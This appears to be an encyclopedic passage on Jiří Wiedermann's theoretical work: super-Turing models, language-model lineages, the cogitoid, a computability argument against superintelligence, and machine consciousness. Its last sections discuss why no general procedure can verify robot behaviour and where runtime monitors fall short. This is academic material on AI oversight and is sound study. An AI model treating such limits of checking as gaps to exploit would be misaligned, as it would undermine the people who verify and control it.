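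They also studied a fast version, in which every message arrives in one unit of time. In polynomial time, it can solve the same problems as a machine with polynomial memory and polynomial advice, like a machine of the second class that receives advice. But it may need exponentially many sites, so it is subject to the physical limits that Wiedermann had taken seriously in his work on parallel machines.

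### Where the extra power comes from

In the early 2000s, the American logician Martin Davis criticized hypercomputation in general, meaning proposed ways of computing more than a Turing machine can. He objected that a machine given uncomputable information has not produced its uncomputable answers unaided. In the halting example, no Turing machine can find the right number for every length, so whoever supplies those numbers has already done the uncomputable part.

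Wiedermann and van Leeuwen conceded much of this in the 2001 paper itself. They wrote that uncomputable information can enter a system through its architecture or from an external source. They also asked whether anyone could use such machines to solve concrete undecidable problems (those, like the halting problem, that no algorithm settles in every case) and answered "(un)fortunately, no". They still claimed that a standard Turing machine working in the classical manner cannot simulate real networks, because many people change these networks in unpredictable ways.

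But unpredictable changes are not necessarily uncomputable. Nobody can predict next year's software updates, but some program might generate the whole sequence of them, and no finite record could rule this out. In van Leeuwen and Wiedermann's favour, there are far more infinite sequences than programs, so if the updates depended on truly random events, the sequence would almost certainly be uncomputable. Random advice would be of little use, though. Researchers have known since the 1950s that tossing coins does not let a machine solve any particular problem it could not solve otherwise.

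The result also depends on the system running forever, as van Leeuwen and Wiedermann pointed out. After any finite time there have been only finitely many updates, and a programmer could have built them all into one ordinary machine at the start. So the theorem does not imply that the Internet has ever done anything a Turing machine could not. It seems more useful as a precise description of systems whose full program nobody can write in advance than as evidence of a new computing power.

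In *The Emergent Computational Potential of Evolving Artificial Living Systems* (2002), Wiedermann and van Leeuwen applied the same models to living things. They represented each organism as a finite device with inputs and outputs, and estimated the computational power of communities without assuming any particular algorithm for their behaviour. In *Can Cognitive and Intelligent Systems Outperform Turing Machines?*, Wiedermann argued that cognitive systems more powerful than Turing machines might exist in principle. The objection about outside information applies here too, since an evolving community's extra power has to come from uncomputable changes in its members or surroundings.

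### Computation as the generation of knowledge

From 2013 the two men wrote more about what computation is, starting with *Rethinking computation*, a paper for a symposium in Exeter called "The Scandal of Computation". They proposed seeing computations as processes that generate knowledge, whereas the usual definitions describe a mechanism, such as a device that changes symbols on a tape by fixed rules. *Large Language Models and the Extended Church-Turing Thesis* (Wiedermann and van Leeuwen, 2024) explains that this view emphasises the meaning of what a machine computes rather than how it does so. An abacus and a pocket calculator work in almost entirely different ways, but someone can use either to find out that 7 × 8 is 56.

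In 2014 they applied the idea to the "observer-relativity problem". The American philosopher John Searle had argued that nothing is a computer in itself, because somebody has to interpret its physical states as symbols. With enough ingenuity, one could read a computation into the moving molecules of a wall. The knowledge view offers a reason not to count the wall as a computer, since nobody learns anything from it. It is less clear that this answers Searle, because whether a process yields knowledge may also depend on who is interpreting it. Wiedermann and van Leeuwen continued to develop the account until at least 2019, when they issued a report on a general theory of computational processes. They acknowledge the difficulty that knowledge has no agreed definition.

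### Language models

In their 2024 paper, Wiedermann and van Leeuwen returned to a claim they had made in 2001 and called the extended Church–Turing thesis. The thesis is that interactive Turing machines with advice can model all effective information processing, including systems that interact, change and never stop. Complexity theorists usually use this name for a different claim, about how efficiently Turing machines can simulate other computers. Wiedermann and van Leeuwen asked whether their thesis also holds for large language models, programs that learn from huge amounts of text to predict the next word or part of a word. They described the paper as "pre-formal" and only outlined most of the proofs.

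Wiedermann and van Leeuwen began with a single trained language model. Its weights are fixed numbers of limited precision, and it can use only a limited amount of text at a time, called its context window. They treated the model as deterministic, so the same text always leads to the same next word. Such a model has finitely many possible configurations, so a finite automaton that produces output can reproduce its behaviour. With a vocabulary of 50,000 words and a window of 1,000 words, the automaton might need a state for each of about 10⁴⁷⁰⁰ possible texts. It would be too large to build, and it would explain less about the model's answers than the model's own structure does.

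For the converse, they outlined how a language model could imitate any such automaton on inputs up to a chosen length. Each rule of the automaton, such as "in state 3, on reading 1, write 0 and go to state 5", becomes one word of an artificial language. The model learns to pick the only rule that fits the current state and symbol. Wiedermann and van Leeuwen concluded that fixed models and finite automata are equally powerful, but this direction is weaker because an automaton accepts inputs of any length. Once the length is limited, a large enough table of answers could replace the automaton.

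They used a similar idea to simulate a Turing machine with limited memory. Each "word" is a complete snapshot of the machine's working tapes, and a "sentence" is a computation. Since the machine is deterministic, each word has only one correct successor. The vocabulary at least doubles with each extra tape square, so a model of fixed size cannot simulate every Turing machine on every input.

This limit is much less dramatic than it sounds, because an ordinary laptop with fixed memory is also a finite-state device. It also applies only to the model by itself. The paper cites Dale Schuurmans, who showed in 2023 that a language model with an external memory can simulate any Turing machine without changing its weights. Many AI systems now give a model such a memory by letting it read and write files.

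Wiedermann and van Leeuwen also suggested that the finiteness of language models explained why they were poor at simple arithmetic, logic and planning when the training data contained too few examples. Later models became far better at all three while remaining finite, so finiteness cannot have been the main obstacle.

The paper then turns to lineages of language models, in which each fixed model replaces the last and inherits its accumulated knowledge. A company might introduce a new model because of a technical advance or because the old one has reached a memory limit. Wiedermann and van Leeuwen argued that such lineages have the same power as interactive Turing machines with advice. To simulate a lineage, the Turing machine receives a full description of each new model as advice. To simulate the Turing machine, the lineage moves to a new model whenever the machine's memory no longer fits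 in the current one or new advice arrives. The argument is essentially the 2001 proof with language models in place of automata.

They call these lineages "super-Turing", meaning that an interactive Turing machine without advice cannot simulate them, not that they can solve undecidable problems. Even this is true of only some lineages. If a computable rule produces all the models, an ordinary interactive machine can follow the rule. The models that companies have released so far form a finite list, which one Turing machine could contain. The result also only weakly supports the extended thesis, because advice can describe any sequence of digital machines.

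Wiedermann and van Leeuwen nevertheless conclude that generating knowledge is in general not an algorithmic process, because they define knowledge as what computations generate and count lineages with uncomputable changes as computations. The conclusion follows from these definitions, but it concerns only some knowledge, since a Turing machine that lists the prime numbers also generates knowledge in this sense, by a simple algorithm. They also raise the alternative of changing the meaning of "computable" to include whatever an interactive Turing machine can do with advice, and they leave the choice open.

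## From neural networks to models of mind and the limits of AI

Wiedermann came to the study of the mind through neuromata, the on-off neural networks he had analysed with Šíma. In *Towards Computational Models of the Brain*, Wiedermann (1996) treated them as the simplest model of a brain, able to recognise patterns quickly but not much else. He wanted a description on three levels: a specification of mental abilities such as language at the top, a plausible machine at the bottom, and between them a small set of basic operations from which the higher abilities could be built. He thought the middle level was the key to understanding the brain and the place where computer science could help most.

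None of the existing models satisfied Wiedermann. The American computer scientist Leslie Valiant had designed programmable neurons with great precision, but it was hard to explain complicated thought in terms of single neurons. Les Goldschlager, in Sydney, had started instead from concepts, which he described as patterns of activity spreading over a surface. His model explained convincingly how one thought leads to another, but it was too vague for proofs. Three months after the survey, Wiedermann (1996) introduced his own model in *The Cogitoid*. It kept Goldschlager's concepts and gave them exact rules.

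In *Towards Machines That Can Think*, Wiedermann (1997) asked whether machines could already think and answered "no, unfortunately, not yet". Simulating every neuron of a human brain was far beyond the computers of the time, and giving a machine something like a human upbringing might be technically impossible. Text was the most convenient source of knowledge for a machine, so he considered one educated only by reading. He expected such a machine to be of enormous interest, but "crippled" by its lack of perception and hardly able to pass Turing's test, in which a machine tries to pass for a person in conversation. Language models trained mostly on text have since attracted the interest he expected, but they have also passed versions of the test, so he overestimated how much perception it requires.

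In a position paper published in 1999, he urged theoretical computer scientists to take up the subject. The report version, *Simulating the Mind* (Wiedermann 1998), lists ten open problems. For example, researchers had not agreed on how to define the higher mental functions or how to prove that a system thinks or has free will. He also suggested that the models of mind could all simulate one another, and that interactive Turing machines might capture the intuitive notion of a mind as ordinary Turing machines capture the notion of an algorithm.

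### How the cogitoid works

In the simpler version of the model, a concept is a set of features. A dog might be {furry, four-legged, barking} and a cat {furry, four-legged, mewing}. The features they share form a more abstract concept, and all their features together form a more concrete one. In *The Cogitoid*, Wiedermann (1998) dropped the features and assumed only that any two concepts have a largest common abstraction and a smallest concept containing both.

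Every concept has a strength, which starts at zero. So does every association from one concept to another, and an association can be excitatory or inhibitory. A few special concepts, the "affects", stand for pleasure and pain. The cogitoid then repeats a cycle of six phases:

1. It outputs the concepts that are active from the previous cycle and reads new ones from its surroundings. Each input also activates its abstractions, so seeing a dog activates "furry".
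2. It activates the most excited of the inactive concepts. If the active concepts excite "food" with a strength of 7 and inhibit it with a strength of 2, its excitation is 5, and it beats "door" with 4.
3. It marks the active concepts as positive or negative according to the pleasure or pain they contain. Without either, they count as positive.
4. It strengthens the active concepts and the associations from earlier ones to those that followed. A positive concept gains excitatory associations and a negative one gains inhibitory associations.
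5. It weakens the concepts that are not active, along with their associations, which is how it forgets.
6. It switches off the older concepts and keeps the new ones for the next cycle.

A cogitoid forms associations from the inputs a trainer chooses, without being programmed. If the trainer repeatedly presents A followed by B, and at other times B followed by C, then A alone will later activate B and then C, although the trainer never presented the whole sequence.

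Wiedermann's main test was conditioning, the kind of learning that Ivan Pavlov studied in dogs. Suppose food already makes the cogitoid salivate, and the trainer several times presents a bell together with food, followed by a cycle with no input. The cogitoid forms a joint concept, "bell and food". When the bell later rings alone, it activates the joint concept in the next cycle because the two are similar, and food also becomes active as an abstraction of that concept. One cycle later, food activates salivation. The response eventually fades because the association with "no input" grows each time until it is stronger than the one with salivation.

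In this last part of the explanation, the association from food to "no input" also grows during training, so prolonged training with bell and food together would apparently weaken the response to food, which is not what happens in dogs. Wiedermann gave only proof sketches, and several of them assume that one association stays stronger than another "for some time". They show that suitable strengths produce the behaviour, but not how fast an animal learns.

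He also explained learning from reward and punishment. Suppose a dog barks at the doorbell and its owner scolds it, but only indoors. The cogitoid joins "indoors", "doorbell" and "pain" into one concept, which acquires an inhibitory association with barking. After a few punishments, the dog stops barking indoors but still barks at the doorbell elsewhere. Once the barking stops, nothing strengthens the inhibitory association, and forgetting gradually removes it. Wiedermann compared this with the common experience that good habits are easier to reinforce than bad ones are to suppress.

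Punishment can also work backwards through a learned sequence of actions. If the last action always brings pain, the cogitoid first drops that action, then the one before it, and so on back to the point where the context of the punishment began. Programmers would call this backtracking, in which a search program that reaches a dead end returns to the last point where it had a choice.

With a tape attached, a cogitoid can learn to imitate a Turing machine. The trainer presents each rule as a pair, with the current state and symbol first and the correct action second. If the machine rarely uses a rule, the cogitoid eventually forgets it and the imitation fails. Wiedermann therefore suggested that the cogitoid keep rehearsing the rules as it works.

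In *The Cogitoid*, Wiedermann and Beran (2003) reported the first experiments, done at Charles University. A "computational bacterium" with a cogitoid for a mind learned to move along a line towards food, but only if the designers set its pleasures and pains properly. It also needed something to do before it had learned anything, so they gave it a body with simple built-in reflexes. The cogitoid observed what its body did and later took over control. In a harder experiment, the designers gave a blind agent sight, which it learned to use to avoid collisions.

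These are very simple tasks for a theory of mind. Wiedermann and Beran also expected large cogitoids to develop language, thinking and a rudimentary form of consciousness. They acknowledged that they had arguments but no theorems for this, because the interactions among so many concepts were too difficult to analyse.

### Mirror neurons and a body

From 2003 the body became central to Wiedermann's models. In the 1990s, neuroscientists had found "mirror neurons" in monkeys, which fire both when the animal performs an action and when it sees another perform it. Nývltová lists several of his papers from 2003 that use such neurons to connect perception with action and to explain learning by imitation. An agent that has the same internal code for seeing a wave and for waving can copy the gesture without first working out which movements produce it. *Towards Conscious Humanoid Robots* gives an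 agent two internal models of the world. One records which perceptions and movements go together, and the agent uses it to place itself in its surroundings. The other describes how they follow one another over time and controls the agent's behaviour. Both depend entirely on the agent's body and past experience, so two robots with the same program but different limbs would come to represent the world differently. Wiedermann presented the idea to general readers in a Czech article, *Chtěli byste být mozkem v baňce?* ("Would you like to be a brain in a vat?") (Wiedermann, 2006).

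### The argument against superintelligence

In 1997 Wiedermann concluded that biological systems, including brains, could not compute more than Turing machines. He cited a result that even a tiny amount of random noise reduces a neural network with continuous values to roughly the power of a finite automaton. After his work with van Leeuwen on evolving systems, he argued that biological systems could exceed Turing machines. The two positions are compatible, because the noise result concerns a fixed network and the later argument concerns an endless series of uncomputable changes, but he had clearly become much more willing to credit minds with super-Turing power.

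Wiedermann's *On Super-Turing Computing Power and Hierarchies of Artificial General Intelligence Systems* (2010) applies the evolving models to machines with general intelligence. It also claims that such systems form an infinite hierarchy, in which each can solve strictly more problems than the one before. Wiedermann published the full argument in 2012 in the journal *Cognitive Computation*, in an article that Nývltová lists as *A Computability Argument Against Superintelligence*.

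He measured intelligence by the class of problems a system can solve, and ranked those problems in the arithmetical hierarchy, which logicians use to sort unsolvable problems by difficulty. The halting problem is on the first level. If a program stops, running it will eventually show that. Whether a program stops on only finitely many inputs is a second-level question. Running the program cannot settle this, because it may always stop on another input. A device that could answer every halting question could confirm that there are only finitely many such inputs by checking whether the program stops on any input above 1, then above 2, and so on, until the answer was "no". If there were infinitely many, it would keep checking forever.

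Wiedermann argued that human-level intelligence reaches no higher than this second level, called Σ₂, and defined superintelligence as any level above the human one. Σ₂ already contains problems whose difficulty grows faster than any computable function, as the busy beaver sequence does. The longest-running two-symbol Turing machines with two, three, four and five states stop after 6, 21, 107 and 47,176,870 steps. The futurist Ray Kurzweil had predicted superintelligence from the exponential growth of computing power. Wiedermann replied that exponential growth is not enough even for problems in Σ₂, let alone the level above.

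He was right about the hardware, since a Turing machine cannot solve the halting problem however fast it runs. His argument about people is weaker. He set an upper limit on human intelligence, but to show that machines cannot surpass people he needed a lower limit. If people are far below Σ₂, a machine could be well above them and still far below Σ₂. Nobody has shown that people can solve even the halting problem in general. A person answers finitely many questions in a lifetime, and some ordinary program could contain all the answers.

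Most people who discuss superintelligence also use the word for a machine that does better than people at real tasks, including research. The formal argument places almost no limit on such a machine. In May 2026, the news site The Decoder reported that an OpenAI model had disproved Paul Erdős's 1946 unit distance conjecture, about how many pairs of points in a plane can be exactly one unit apart. A proof is a finite text, so a Turing machine could in principle find it by checking every possible text in turn. A result like this therefore neither confirms nor refutes Wiedermann's claim about Σ₂, and a machine could outdo every mathematician without contradicting that claim.

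He seems to have seen the difference himself. The title of the 2011 conference version, which Nývltová lists, says that the singularity, the moment when computers overtake people, might be close, but that "the next interesting level of intelligence" is out of reach. That year he also gave a talk called "When computers are more intelligent than people" at a software conference in Bratislava.

### Minimal machine consciousness

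Wiedermann's 1997 survey described Goldschlager's view that a thought is conscious when it is active at the same time as the concept of self. More than twenty years later, Wiedermann and van Leeuwen looked for the minimum a machine would need to be conscious. Utrecht University lists their first paper on "minimal machine consciousness" under 2019 and a "manifesto", presented at SOFSEM, under 2021.

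Their machine is a finite automaton that controls a body with sensors and motors. An ordinary controller picks its next state from its current state and sensor readings, but theirs also receives feedback on how well the sensors and motors are working. They call such a system minimally conscious if it knows its current state and what its sensors report, monitors how its sensors and motors perform, behaves in ways that depend on this knowledge, and broadcasts each change of state to all its parts.

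A cleaning robot shows how little this requires. Suppose it signals its wheels to turn and they slip on a rug. Without feedback, it would record that it had moved a metre and clean the wrong part of the room. With feedback, it enters a state that means "stuck" and signals this to its other parts, so the brush stops and the route planner searches for another route. Such a robot doesn't need language, a large memory or super-Turing power.

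The obvious objection is that the robot may register that it is stuck without feeling anything. The Australian philosopher David Chalmers calls this gap the "hard problem" of consciousness. Someone could explain everything a brain does, including how it monitors itself, without explaining why experience accompanies any of it. The four conditions describe only functions, so the objection applies to them. Wiedermann and van Leeuwen addressed it in a 2025 report, *Towards understanding and dissolving the hard problem of consciousness*. Dissolving a problem means showing that the question is wrongly posed, rather than finding the missing explanation. If that works, a machine that meets the right functional conditions needs nothing more to be conscious. People who share Chalmers's intuition will probably answer that experience is the one thing they cannot be mistaken about, and engineering cannot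 settle that dispute. The conditions are still useful to a designer, who can check whether a robot meets them.

None of the four conditions mentions a brain, so they do not restrict consciousness to people or animals. In May 2025 Wiedermann and van Leeuwen gave a paper in Czech on non-human consciousness at a conference on cognition and artificial life in Piešťany, Slovakia.

### Checking what robots will do

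In papers of 2021 and 2022, Wiedermann and van Leeuwen argued that no general procedure can verify that robots behave ethically or legally. The title of the 2022 paper, *Validating non-trivial semantic properties of autonomous robots*, uses terms from Rice's theorem, which the American logician Henry Gordon Rice published in 1953. A semantic property concerns what a program does rather than how its code is written, and it is non-trivial if some programs have it and others do not. Rice proved that, for any such property, no algorithm can decide for every program whether the program has it.

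The reasoning also applies to robots. Suppose an inspector had a method to determine, for every control program, whether the robot will ever break a certain law. An engineer could take any program P and build an otherwise harmless robot that runs P and breaks the law if and only if P stops. The inspector's method would then determine whether P stops. Since no algorithm can do that for every P, the method cannot exist. This holds however precisely the law is written, and whether or not philosophers agree about ethics.

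But this rules out only a method that works for every robot. An engineer can prove that one particular program is safe, or use a controller with so few states that a computer can check them all. Checking a large finite controller may take impractically long, as Wiedermann and Šíma's result on neural networks had shown. Another option is a monitor that blocks a forbidden action before the robot performs it. This works for a speed limit, which the monitor can test at every moment, but not for a duty to help someone eventually, because the robot could always still help later. An inspector can also reject any robot that lacks a proof of safety, though this excludes some harmless ones.

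### Speaking to the public

Wiedermann has regularly spoken and written about these subjects outside the university. He gave a talk on new robots at the software conference in Bratislava in 2009, and in 2022 he and van Leeuwen wrote a chapter on self-driving cars for a Czech book on automated transport. In 2024 they contributed the chapter "Artificial intelligence as a lift to our future" to *Proč se nebát umělé inteligence?* ("Why not to be afraid of artificial intelligence?"), a collection edited by Vladimír Mařík and two colleagues. Utrecht University also lists a revised English version of the chapter, with "pathway" instead of "lift" in the title.

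The image is optimistic, which suits a book meant to calm its readers. It is also compatible with what Wiedermann and van Leeuwen had recently argued, that nobody can verify the behaviour of robots in general. The same is true of all software, including the programs that control aircraft and real lifts, and engineers make those programs safe enough by testing and restricting each design. The comparison is less reassuring for systems that keep learning after they have been tested, which Wiedermann and van Leeuwen had been modelling since 2001.
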